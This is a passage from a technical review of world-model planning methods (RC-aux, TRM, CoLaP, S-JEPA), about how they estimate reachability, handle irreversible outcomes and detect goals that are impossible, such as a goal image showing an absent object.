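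A designer could add a rule that rejects a goal when no plan scores highly, but a single wrongly high score could then let an impossible goal through. With 300 plans of five steps, the test would depend on the highest of 1,200 scores. If each score had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly high, about 70% of impossible goals would pass. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

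Such a test would also reject distant goals. The head's budget is the number of actions left in the current plan, not the 50 or 60 allowed in the whole episode, so a low score can mean that the goal is slightly too far for one plan. Scoring the current image against the goal with a much larger budget would avoid this, but only if training had included budgets that large.

### Results on five tasks

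Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel that had received extra training, so that longer training alone could not explain a gain. Each method attempted 250 episodes per task. Bai and Xiong later ran their own comparison on four of the tasks, using plain latent distance for both methods. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | LeWorldModel, extra training | RC-aux | LeWorldModel, Bai and Xiong | RC-aux, Bai and Xiong |
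|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| Reacher, a simple arm | 82.8 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| PushT | 91.2 | 90.8 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Wall, navigation around an obstacle | 52.8 | 83.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Moving a cube | 72.8 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 81.6 |

RC-aux improved results on four of the five tasks in the original comparison, with by far the largest gain on Wall. Hokkaido University's project page, *Predictive but Not Plannable*, gives a slightly larger gain on Wall because it compares RC-aux with the original LeWorldModel, which succeeded in 50.4% of attempts. On the same 250 Wall episodes, RC-aux succeeded in 85 where the original failed, and failed in only two where the original succeeded. Bai and Xiong also found gains on three tasks and a small loss on PushT, but their largest gain was on the cube.

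The reachability head is only part of the reason for these gains. RC-aux also trains the world model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, whereas LeWorldModel trains only on single steps. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately, without the discount except in the fifth row:

| Training | TwoRoom | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training only | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Multi-step prediction | 86.4 | 69.6 |
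| Reachability head | 92.4 | 60.0 |
| Both | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| Both, with the discount during planning | 98.0 | 83.6 |
| Multi-step prediction and a head that predicts steps | 87.6 | 63.6 |

In TwoRoom, most of the gain comes from the reachability head. On Wall, multi-step prediction alone provides about 17 points of the 31-point gain, so the headline result is weaker evidence about reachability than it looks. On the cube task, the discount was switched off, so the head could help only by changing the embeddings during training.

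The last row replaces the reachability head with one that predicts the recorded number of steps, which a user could also compare with a budget. This variant did worse than RC-aux on both tasks, and worse than multi-step prediction alone on Wall. The planner used neither head in this comparison, so the result shows that training with budgets produced better embeddings for planning, but it does not show that it produced more accurate judgements of reachability.

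Li and colleagues don't report how often the head's scores are correct, or whether the agent reaches goals with a score of 0.9 about nine times in ten. An appendix shows high scores for selected rollouts on Wall and TwoRoom, but they don't test the head on unreachable goals, so we can't tell how often those would also score highly.

### Trajectory reachability models

The trajectory reachability model (TRM), another method from May 2026, uses no budget. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the world model frozen and train a head to predict the number of steps between two states, given in random order, much like Singh's temporal head. Taking both states from the same recording avoids the false labels that RC-aux gets from mixing recordings, but it also means that TRM, like Singh's head, never trains on an unreachable pair.

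Used as the planning cost in TwoRoom, TRM raised LeWorldModel's average success rate from 7.0% to 96.7% on 100 distant goals, half of them across the wall. With PLDM, another world model, success rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. When Li, Wang and colleagues shuffled the step labels, success fell to 0% with both models. They chose goals the agent could reach within its 50 actions, so these results don't show how TRM treats an impossible goal.

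They also found a reason latent distance fails in TwoRoom. The directions in the embedding that encode the agent's position contribute only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared latent distance. On a set of 40 goals, planning with those directions alone raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%.

The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a test of seven LeWorldModel checkpoints on nearer TwoRoom goals, TRM improved four, made no difference to two and lowered the other's success rate from 90% to 60%. On Reacher, latent distance succeeded in about 89% of attempts, while the larger of two TRM heads reached 94% in one evaluation and 79% in another.

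In the TRM experiments on TwoRoom, the number of recorded steps between two states had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest path between them, but only 0.78 when the path went through the doorway. RC-aux also derives its labels from recorded step counts, so those labels may be least reliable for trips through narrow passages.

The training pairs also have to include long trips. With the same number of pairs, TRM succeeded in 97.5% of attempts when the pairs covered whole recordings and 36.7% when the two states in each pair were at most 50 steps apart. In another test, including more pairs with one state near the doorway raised success from 7% to 60%.

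Accurate labels did not make up for gaps in the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a similar head on true path lengths, but with no states close to the doorway. The agent reached none of its goals, even though half the training pairs crossed the wall. When half the training states were near the doorway, it reached all of them.

A head trained on true path lengths also depended partly on the layout it had learned. When the researchers moved the doorway, the agent reached 70% of its goals with the doorway in one new position and 44% with it in another. When they turned the wall from vertical to horizontal, the agent reached none of its goals, although the new wall also had a doorway.

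## Planning around irreversible outcomes: CoLaP

RC-aux and TRM predict a single future for each plan. If an action sometimes fails irreversibly, that future may not include the failure. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), which accounts for the possibility that an action makes a reachable goal unreachable. CoLaP adds three components to a frozen LeWorldModel and learns from recordings without rewards.

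### A short route across the ice

Suppose an agent can reach its goal in 10 chunks by crossing a patch of ice, where a chunk is five consecutive actions. Halfway across, it has a 50% chance of falling through and staying stuck for the rest of the episode. A detour around the ice takes 20 chunks and is safe. Chowdhury and colleagues count a failed attempt as lasting the whole episode, here 50 chunks, so the expected times are

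direct route: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks; detour: 20 chunks.

Counting a failure as 50 chunks keeps the average finite, but that penalty may be too small. If the chance of falling is p, the direct route takes 10 + 40p chunks on average, which is less than 20 whenever p is below 25%. A planner that minimises this average would accept a 20% chance of getting stuck for good to save two chunks. Like the successor distance, the average mixes travel time with the chance of arriving. Someone whose robot would sink through the ice might want a much larger penalty.

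### Sampling several futures

LeWorldModel learns by minimising squared error, so when an action has two possible outcomes, its best prediction is their average. On the ice, that average lies somewhere between the embedding of an agent that has crossed and the embedding of one that has fallen.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner with only the average prediction must sometimes choose badly, by constructing two environments where that average is the same. With the numbers from the ice example, crossing always works in the first environment and takes 10 chunks, while in the second it fails half the time and takes 30 on average. The detour takes 20 in both. The planner has the same information in both environments, so it picks the same route, and in one of them that route averages 10 chunks longer than the other. More search can't fix this. In tests on four tasks, giving a single-future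 planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised its average success from 59.6% to only 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for CoLaP.

CoLaP therefore adds a sampler, a small network that takes a predicted embedding and some random noise and outputs a correction to the embedding. Different noise gives different outcomes, and each becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Training minimises

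(average distance from a sample to the actual next embedding) − ½ · (average distance between two samples).

The second term lowers the total when samples are spread out. Suppose crossing and falling are equally likely and their embeddings are 1 apart. If every sample is at the midpoint, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, for a total of 0.5. If half the samples are at each outcome, the first term is still 0.5, but two samples are 0.5 apart on average, so the total falls to 0.25.

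The sampler learns from 5,000 recordings that LeWorldModel never saw, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. Moments near a hazard are rare, so Chowdhury and colleagues raise their share to as much as half of the sampler's training sequences. They find these moments using positions logged by the simulator. Oversampling them doesn't bias the predicted chance of falling, but it requires someone to know where the hazards are, which may be difficult outside a simulator.

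The sampler was checked with a linear classifier trained to recognise embeddings of fallen agents and broken arms. Just before real failures, the classifier typically labelled LeWorldModel's single prediction as safe. Across four tasks, the share of sampled futures that showed a failure was higher before a real failure than before a safe outcome in 85% to 94% of comparisons, compared with 59% to 71% for the single prediction.

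### Why a symmetric distance makes a fall look cheap

Sampling a fall is useful only if the planner's score puts the fallen agent far from the goal. Let z be the agent on the ice and z′ the same agent one chunk later, after falling through. The fall takes one chunk, so d(z, z′) is at most 1. A symmetric distance must give the same number for the way back, and the triangle inequality then gives

d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g).

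If the agent was 5 chunks from the goal before the fall, a symmetric distance can put it at most 6 chunks away afterwards, even though it can no longer reach the goal. More training can't fix this, because the limit applies to any symmetric distance that correctly gives the fall a length of one chunk.

CoLaP's score for a plan also includes the time spent during the plan, so a fall can add more than one chunk to the score. With a symmetric distance, a fall adds at most three times the number of chunks planned ahead, or 15 for CoLaP's usual 5 chunks. The direct route in the ice example would then score at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5, so the planner would still choose it over the detour.

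### Learning that no recording leads back

CoLaP's distance is a quasimetric of the same form as the one in *Progress-JEPA*. CoLaP learns it from LeWorldModel's frozen embeddings, using Wang and colleagues' objective, which pushes random pairs of states apart while limiting the distance across each recorded move. The recordings contain falls but no recoveries, so even without failure labels, the distance into a fall stays at 1 or less while the distance out grows, as with the ledge in the four-state world.

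The theory behind QRL does not cover unreachable goals, but a cap on the distance solves this problem. Let n(s, g) be the smallest number of recorded moves that lead from s to g, or infinity if no chain of recorded moves does. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with a cap C, the ideal result of training is

d(s, g) = min(n(s, g), C)

for every pair of states that training can draw. A goal that no recorded route reaches has a distance of exactly C. They set C to 50 chunks, or 250 actions, which is more than any of their test episodes allows.

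The implementation only approximates this cap. As in QRL, the push on a pair of states fades gradually as the distance between them grows. In CoLaP it falls to half strength at 50 chunks, so the estimated distance to an unreachable goal may somewhat exceed 50. Routes that combine several recordings also depend on how well the network generalises, because two recordings rarely contain exactly the same embedding.

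The planner applies the distance to sampled embeddings, which differ slightly from real ones. Singh's temporal head became much less accurate on imagined states, and CoLaP uses a second limit to try to prevent a similar loss of accuracy. During training, it adds a little noise to an embedding and limits the distance between the original and noisy versions to 0.5 chunks in both directions. Where this limit holds, the triangle inequality implies that the noise changes the distance to any goal by at most 0.5 chunks.

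This would be a problem if a failure changed the embedding as little as the noise does, because the limit would then make the estimated distance back from the failure short. In the tests, the agent or object turns dark after a failure, so the images differ clearly. But a gripper with a burnt-out motor may look the same as a working one, and if their embeddings are also the same, any distance computed from them will be the same for both.

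CoLaP scores a plan by sampling eight futures. For each, it adds the time before reaching the goal to the distance remaining at the end of the plan. It then averages the eight sums.

The third component, branching, lets the later part of a plan depend on what the agent observes. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 chunks, but one of them, chosen at random, is locked, and trying it first adds 8 chunks. Guessing takes 14 chunks on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 chunks, for a total of 12. A planner that commits to a single sequence of actions can't act on what the switch shows, so it never checks. CoLaP sorts its sampled futures into two groups by what the agent would observe after one or two chunks, and can choose a different continuation for each group.

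### Results on nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues built nine tasks by adding randomness to LeWorldModel's four environments. Seven have a hazard with irreversible consequences, and a typical crossing of it fails half the time. Each method made 50 attempts per task with each of four random seeds. The third column below is a planner that uses CoLaP's distance but only LeWorldModel's single prediction, and GCIVL is the value-learning method from the maze experiments, here trained on LeWorldModel's embeddings. The numbers are success rates in per cent:

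| Task | Original planner | One future, CoLaP's distance | CoLaP | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, ice patch | 75.0 | 77.5 | 99.5 | 67.0 |
| TwoRoom, cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0 | 57.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| TwoRoom, random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TwoRoom, locked door, nothing irreversible | 0.0 | 60.5 | 71.0 | 0.0 |
| Reacher, thin patch that breaks the arm | 60.5 | 67.5 | 92.0 | 78.0 |
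| Reacher, wider patch | 57.0 | 69.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| PushT-Pit, the block can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 31.0 |
| PushT-Pusher, the pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Cube-Drop, the cube can fall into a hole | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 53.6 | 66.8 | 56.9 |

CoLaP replans more often than the original planner, but this doesn't seem to explain its higher success rate. On the four navigation and reaching tasks with a hazard, CoLaP with all three components removed succeeded in 55.4% of attempts, slightly less than the original planner. Adding only the learned distance raised this to 67.9%, and adding only the sampler raised it to 61.9%. Adding both raised it to 88.9%. They work much better together because the sampler makes falls count in the plan's score and the learned distance penalizes them heavily.

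The same four tasks provide a direct test of the symmetry argument. All the planners in this test used the same eight sampled futures without branching, and differed only in how they scored them:

| Cost | Average success |
|---|---|
| CoLaP's asymmetric distance | 88.9% |
| Latent distance | 61.9% |
| Symmetric learned distance | 61.1% |
| TEMPO's symmetric temporal distance | 57.8% |

Learning distances in time improved on latent distance only when the learned distance could depend on direction, as the proof suggests. With 32 futures, the gap between the directional and symmetric distances was smaller, at 80.0% against 59.2%. In the cracked-floor task, the symmetric distance was slightly ahead, by 78% to 76%, but the results varied by more than that between seeds.

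Branching added only 1 to 4 points on these four tasks, because the agent can observe nothing beforehand that warns of a fall. On the locked-door task, branching raised success from 59% to 71%. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the learned model and distance with the true simulator and true times, branching raised success on that task from 59% to 87%.

### Failures with blocks and cubes

CoLaP did badly when it had to move objects. On PushT-Pit it succeeded in 13.5% of attempts, below the original planner's 37.5%, and on Cube-Drop it almost always failed.

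Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the safe route on PushT-Pit goes around the pit and starts by moving the pusher away from its position in the goal image. CoLaP plans only five chunks ahead and rarely completes this route, whereas the original planner pushes the block straight across and sometimes avoids losing it in the pit. On Cube-Drop, the arm fills most of the image and the embedding hardly changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and copies the arm's pose from the goal image.

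Caution about the pit can explain only a small part of the poor result on PushT-Pit. With the pit switched off, the planner that combined CoLaP's distance with a single prediction still succeeded in only 19.5% of attempts. The learned distance seems to be a poor guide for pushing the block. This fits Bai and Xiong's finding that latent distance worked better than their learned cost on PushT. On Cube-Drop, the same planner never succeeded, even without the hole.

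### When a missing way back is evidence

If no recording shows an agent recovering from an outcome, that is evidence of irreversibility only if the recordings would probably have shown a recovery had one been possible. Suppose an agent falls and then tries to climb out in 300 recordings, and never succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of seeing no recoveries would be about 5%, so the recordings are fairly good evidence that climbing out is very hard. If the recordings stop at the fall, or the agent never tries to climb out, even 300,000 of them provide no evidence about whether it could.

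CoLaP's training datasets differ in how many return trips they contain. Each Reacher recording consists of 200 random actions, so the arm moves back and forth and the data contain many return trips. The arm breaks in 21.6% of the recordings with the wider patch, and the lack of any return from a broken state stands out. The PushT recordings replay an expert who pushes the block towards a target. The expert has little reason to push the block back, so CoLaP may assign a large distance to the trip from the target to an earlier position even though that trip is possible. TwoRoom lies in between. In the recordings by Maes and colleagues, the agent goes through the door once and doesn't return, so evidence that it can go back has to come from recordings that start in the other room.

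CoLaP can make the same two errors as QRL. It may take a needless detour if the data don't include a return trip that is possible, and it underestimates the danger if the network fails to distinguish a fallen agent from a standing one.

The tests do not show how often either error occurs, because they measure only whether the agent reached its goal, and every goal was reachable at the start. Like RC-aux, CoLaP ranks plans but cannot reject a goal. If a goal were unreachable from the start, the planner would still carry out the plan with the lowest score.

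### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Learning irreversibility from unlabelled recordings predates CoLaP. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues trained a network to put pairs of events from a recording into chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, the change from the first to the second is probably irreversible. In *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ferret gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The intact glass always comes before the broken one, so the network can order the two events with certainty. A rubber ball bounces back onto the table, so it is there both before and after it is on the floor, and the network can only guess the order.

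The agent treats a move as irreversible if the network's confidence in the order exceeds a threshold. One version subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for such moves, and another forbids them and makes the agent choose again. In a pole-balancing task, an agent that chose at random among the permitted moves kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically scored below 3,000.

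Forbidding irreversible moves would be a mistake in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible move, for instance when a target is next to a wall. With the penalty, the agent got stuck less often and still solved nearly all levels. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, and some moves are hard to recognise as reversible, such as one push that takes the player 17 actions to undo.

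Inferring irreversibility from the order of events has the same weakness as inferring it from missing return trips, as CoLaP does. If a recorded agent only ever walks from A to B, A always comes first, and the network learns that the trip is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) makes this criticism, and adds that the method compares only events within a fixed window of time, so it can miss longer ways back. Its alternative keeps, for each state and action, a running average of how often the agent returns to that state within a set number of steps. This average still depends on how the agent behaves, so a low value doesn't mean that the agent couldn't return.

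*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) describes another problem with learning from the order of consecutive states. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, as does one resting safely on the table, so consecutive images of either are identical and have no detectable order. CoLaP avoids this problem because it also compares states where the object has fallen with randomly chosen states, including ones where it is on the table.

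Ordinary recordings may lack return trips. To get better labels, Shaik and Venkataraman save the complete state of a simulator, search for a way back, and then restore the saved state. They call these labels conservative, but if the search misses an existing route, a recoverable state gets labelled irreversible.

They used such labels to train a network that estimates the chance of recovery, and let it take over from the agent when that chance became too low. In a simple navigation task with a small trap, this reduced the share of attempts ending in the trap from 63% to 0%. When a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table, the network detected impending falls very accurately but could not prevent them. In one of the harder settings, the cube fell off in about 95% of attempts with or without the intervention, even when the true labels replaced the network's estimates. By the time the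 network intervened, the cube was already sliding outwards and the arm could not reach around to block it.

If someone can list every action and its possible outcomes, a planner can compute how to undo an action instead of inferring it from data. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give the example of a shopping agent. Undoing an add-to-cart action always costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back into the cart, which costs at least 3 if the order has not shipped and at least 12 if it has, because returning the item alone costs 10. The item may also become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, so the worst-case cost has no limit, even though the agent should eventually succeed. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should act on its own when it can guarantee that the action can be undone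 at low cost, and otherwise ask a person first.

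## A robot arm given a goal image of an absent object: S-JEPA

RC-aux and CoLaP carry out their best plan even when no plan can reach the goal. The arm that stayed still when the pictured object was missing used S-JEPA, a world model that *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* introduced in November 2026. Unlike the other two methods, S-JEPA scores each action sequence by how likely it is to produce the goal. This score is called the energy, and it is lower when the goal is more likely. If every sequence has a high energy, the goal may be out of reach.

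### Restoring the goal from noise

Each S-JEPA training example consists of a recorded state, the actions that followed, and the embedding of the camera image after those actions. Training adds random noise to this embedding, and the network learns to restore the original from the noisy version, the state and the actions. With little noise, the network can almost copy the noisy embedding and ignore the actions, so training draws at least half of its noise levels from the top 30% of the range.

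To score an action sequence a for a goal g, the planner takes four steps:

1. It encodes the goal image as an embedding g.
2. It adds noise to g.
3. It runs the network on the noisy goal, the current state s and the actions a.
4. It measures the squared error between the network's output and g.

The energy is a weighted sum of this error over several noise levels:

E(a, g) = Σ over levels τ of λ_τ · average of ‖f(noisy g, s, a) − g‖²,

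where f is the network and λ_τ is the weight of each level. The main experiments use only two of the 1,000 levels, with one draw of noise at each. At these levels the noisy goal keeps about 28% and 4% of its original strength. The network jumps straight to the end of the sequence, so the planner doesn't have to imagine the steps in between.

Suppose an embedding is a single number. One action sequence ends at 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another always ends at 6. For an ideal network, these are the errors:

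| Goal | Noise | Sequence ending at 0 or 10 | Sequence ending at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very strong | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | Weak | 0 | 16 |
| 20 | Very strong | 225 | 196 |
| 20 | Weak | 100 | 196 |

Very strong noise hides the goal completely, so the best output for the first sequence is the average of its two outcomes, 5, and the error is the squared distance from 5 to the goal. With weak noise, the noisy goal is still close to 10, and the network can recover the original goal because 10 is one of the possible outcomes. Neither sequence can reach a goal of 20, and the errors for that goal stay high at both noise levels.

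The rows with very strong noise show what latent-distance planners compute. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* proves that, as the noise grows, the error approaches the squared distance between the average predicted embedding and the goal. In the example, that distance favours the sequence that never reaches 10. If each sequence has a single outcome with the same Gaussian spread, the sequences rank in the same order as under latent distance at every noise level. The energy can improve on latent distance only when the actions leave the outcome uncertain.

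### A bound that favours low energies

The link to likelihood comes from Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, who showed that a suitably weighted denoising error limits how unlikely the data can be under the model. For a goal, the result is

−log p(g | s, a) ≤ ½ ∫ E_γ(a, g) dγ + C,

where p is the likelihood according to the model, γ is the ratio of signal to noise, E_γ is the error at that ratio, and C is the same for every action sequence.

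A low energy therefore guarantees that the goal is fairly likely according to the model. The two sides are equal only if the network has learned to remove the noise perfectly, and otherwise the left-hand side can be far below the right, so a high energy can mean either that the goal is unlikely or that the network restored it badly. Any method that warns about impossible goals needs to distinguish these cases.

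The bound also covers all noise levels, but the planner samples only two. This seems to have little effect on ranking. In CALVIN, a simulated table-top benchmark, the two-level energy had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a version that used 16 levels and four draws of noise at each.

### A wall with a hidden open door

The researchers tested the uncertain case in a simulated world with a wall and two door slots that look the same. In each episode one slot is open and the other is blocked, but the agent can't see which. The goal lies just beyond the wall, midway between the slots. For each of 50 starting positions, they drew 300 random action sequences and ran each one twice, once with each door open. About 6% of the sequences reached the goal in one of the two runs.

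They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each score separated these sequences from the rest. The curve plots the share of good sequences accepted against the share of bad ones accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen good sequence scores better than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

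| Score | AUROC | Goals reached when planning, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| S-JEPA, energy | 0.96 | 43 |
| S-JEPA, distance (strongest noise only) | 0.71 | 21 |
| DINO-WM, latent distance | 0.68 | 19 |

DINO-WM is another world model that predicts each sequence step by step. Of the 300 sequences per start, about 18 can reach the goal and 282 cannot. An AUROC of 0.96 means that, on average, about 11 of those 282 have a lower energy than a given sequence that can reach the goal. With the two distances, the averages are about 82 and 90. DINO-WM's planner failed 31 times, and in 24 of those the agent ended up against the wall opposite the goal, much like the sequence ending at 6 in the example.

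When the same door was always open, 90% of attempts succeeded with either the energy or S-JEPA's distance. When each door was open half the time, 86% succeeded with the energy and 42% with the distance. The comparison used the same trained networks, so the energy's advantage comes from handling uncertain outcomes.

The test shows that the energy can be used to find actions that might reach a goal. This is easier than recognising that no action will, which the test didn't cover because every goal was reachable through one of the doors. The AUROC also compares sequences only with others for the same start and goal, so it doesn't show that a single threshold would work for different goals.

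The test also doesn't show whether the energy distinguishes likely successes from unlikely ones, because each successful sequence worked with exactly one of the two doors. In the one-number example, the error with weak noise would still be about 0 even if the first sequence had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending at 10. The same problem would arise on CoLaP's ice patch, where the chance of falling matters.

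### Ten trials without the object

The physical tests used a robot arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. S-JEPA learned from 29,500 recordings of another kind of arm and then from 200 recordings of this one. Each planning step took 1.2 seconds and returned two movements, the energy of the chosen plan, and the energy of doing nothing.

In one of the absent-object trials, the goal image showed a banana in a bowl, but there was no banana on the table. In all ten trials, the energy of every candidate sequence stayed above the stop level and the arm did not move.

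Robots move by default even when an object is missing. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that still made a grasping motion towards a salad dressing bottle's usual position after the bottle had been removed. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave a simulated arm instructions that named absent objects. The arm started moving in all 200 episodes and completed some other task in 63.5% of them. Training the policy to hold still when given empty or meaningless instructions did not help with absent objects.

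Other trials with S-JEPA's arm suggest that the energy contains useful information about progress. The arm stops when the energy of doing nothing levels off. A person who judged the videos without knowing which planner was in use agreed with this signal in 87 of 100 trials with goal images and 92 of 100 with typed instructions. In 9 of 10 scenes with three goal images, the energies gave the order in which the arm could reach the goals. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

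A flat energy can mean that the task is either finished or impossible. If nothing the arm can do brings the banana any closer, the energy of doing nothing should be flat from the start, and only its height would show that the goal has not been reached. The stop level is therefore crucial, but the paper doesn't give its value or explain how the researchers chose it.

Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error. An arm that wrongly moved in a quarter of such scenes would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

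### No matched test with the object present

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which is how often the arm stays still when the object is present. This could be measured by repeating the ten trials with the same goal images and the object on the table. In the 100 ordinary trials with goal images, the arm completed 85 tasks, so it wrongly stayed still in at most 15. The researchers recorded "no motion" as one type of failure, but they don't say how many of the 15 it accounted for.

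The paper also doesn't report how the baseline behaved with the object missing. The baseline was trained on the same data but planned with latent distance, and it completed 60 of the 100 ordinary tasks. With a suitable threshold, it might have passed the absent-object test too, because an image with a banana is probably far in latent distance from any image the arm can produce without one. In CALVIN, the hand's true distance from its goal position correlated about equally with the energy of doing nothing (0.52) and with latent distance (0.50). The ten trials are therefore evidence that a threshold can detect a missing object, but not that the threshold has to be on the energy.

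Jang and colleagues report both errors for a gate that holds the arm still if an instruction hardly changes the arm's first planned movements compared with an empty instruction. For five of six policies, the gate blocked nearly all empty or meaningless instructions and 0% to 5% of valid ones. For the sixth, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through up to 34% of the meaningless ones.

### Too far or impossible?

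S-JEPA's energy depends on how far ahead the network learned to predict. The researchers took recorded movements towards a goal, shifted the first movement in many directions, and counted how many of the altered versions had a lower energy than the original. A good score puts the original near 0%, and guessing puts it at about 50%. They compared one network trained to look 0.5 seconds ahead with another trained to look 2 seconds ahead:

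| Time to the goal | CALVIN, 0.5-second network | CALVIN, 2-second network | Real arm, 0.5-second network | Real arm, 2-second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 s | 41% | 1.2% | 38% | 3% |
| 2 s | 53% | 1.7% | 47% | 5% |
| 4 s | not tested | not tested | 51% | 31% |

For goals one to two seconds away, the 0.5-second network ranks movements little better than chance. None of the sequences it learned from ends at such a goal, so the goal is unlikely under every candidate movement, as an impossible goal would be. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, the energy then depends on how predictable each movement's outcome is, not on whether the movement leads towards the goal. If every candidate has a high energy, the goal may therefore be reachable but more than half a second away.

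This makes the absent-object result harder to interpret. Those trials apparently used the 0.5-second network, since the paper mentions using the 2-second one on the real arm only in the horizon experiments. Putting a banana in a bowl takes much longer than half a second: in a similar trial, the arm was still carrying a tomato towards a bowl after 18 seconds. Even if a banana had been on the table, the arm could not have produced the goal image within half a second.

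Yet the arm started other tasks that took many seconds, so the stop level did not block every distant goal. In CALVIN, the energy of doing nothing averaged 0.25 when the hand was within 3 cm of its goal position, 0.48 at 15 to 25 cm and 0.51 beyond that. The energy changes so little at larger distances that distant goals would be hard to tell apart, and the paper doesn't show how much higher it would be for an absent object. In one of the three-goal scenes, the arm stacked three blocks in order of their energies, so a higher energy there meant that a goal came later in the sequence, not that it was unreachable.

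A longer training horizon reduces the problem. With goals 2 seconds away, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the 2-second network and 3 of 10 with the other. But the 2-second network already did much worse with goals 4 seconds away, so a longer horizon only shifts the ambiguity to more distant goals.

Better predictions alone may not remove it either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied planners that score imagined states by latent distance. When the planners planned five steps ahead, they ranked expert actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, and a predictor 81 times as large did not extend that range. Even when the real simulator replaced the world model, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. When they planned all the way to the target, the ranking was reliable up to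 at least twenty steps. A user who wants to reject a goal as impossible within a given time would therefore need a model that predicts at least that far ahead.

### Other impossible goals

A missing banana is a favourable case because the goal image differs visibly from anything the arm can produce. A locked drawer is harder because it may look just like an unlocked one. If the recordings contain only drawers that open, S-JEPA will probably predict that this one opens too, and the energy will be low. Small differences are also hard to detect. The paper acknowledges that, from the fixed camera, an object held by the gripper looks almost the same as one just outside it.

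The opposite error is likely when an object is present but hidden, for instance in a closed box. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting a robot move its camera or lift a cover before it decides. The robot tracks the probability that the target is absent separately from the probability that it is present but not yet seen. It correctly declined to grasp in all five trials with the target absent, and found the target in all five trials where a cover hid it. But it wrongly gave up in all five trials where the software reported that moving the camera had failed.

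An unfamiliar goal can also have a misleadingly low energy because some images are easy to restore. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that a denoising model can have a lower average error on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones if the unfamiliar ones are easy enough. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on faces restored pictures of house numbers so well that its errors on the two overlapped. S-JEPA's strong noise makes it harder to restore a goal without using the actions, and working with embeddings instead of pixels may also help. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) found that likelihoods computed from embeddings could match leading detectors of unfamiliar images. Still, the AUROC was 0.87 for a model trained on one set of photographs and tested on a second, but 0.73 with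 the two sets swapped. Like other familiarity tests, these detectors also ignore the agent's current state.

More searching can also produce falsely low energies. When the researchers applied the energy to an existing navigation model, increasing the search from one round to three raised the average path error from 1.12 to 1.31. They explain that the extra rounds led to action sequences that were unlike the training data and had low energy for reasons unrelated to the goal. Penalising unusual actions brought the error down to 1.08. As with RC-aux, a single wrong score could cause an impossible goal to be judged reachable.

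The warning might not appear when the goal is a typed instruction. S-JEPA turns an instruction into a goal by generating an embedding that fits both the words and the current scene. The arm completed 94 of 100 possible tasks from instructions, compared with 85 from images. But if someone asks for a banana that isn't there, the model may generate a goal that is reachable in the current scene and has no banana in it. The energy would then be low, and the arm would do something the user didn't ask for. The ten absent-object trials used only images, so they did not test this.

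The stop level could be set from data for any type of goal. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets an alarm threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like the others, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding all 19. The researchers then count false alarms on 20 more successful runs. For S-JEPA, the calibration runs would have to include the most distant goals the arm is expected to reach, or the threshold would reject those goals along with the impossible ones.

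## Checking reachability estimates against real attempts

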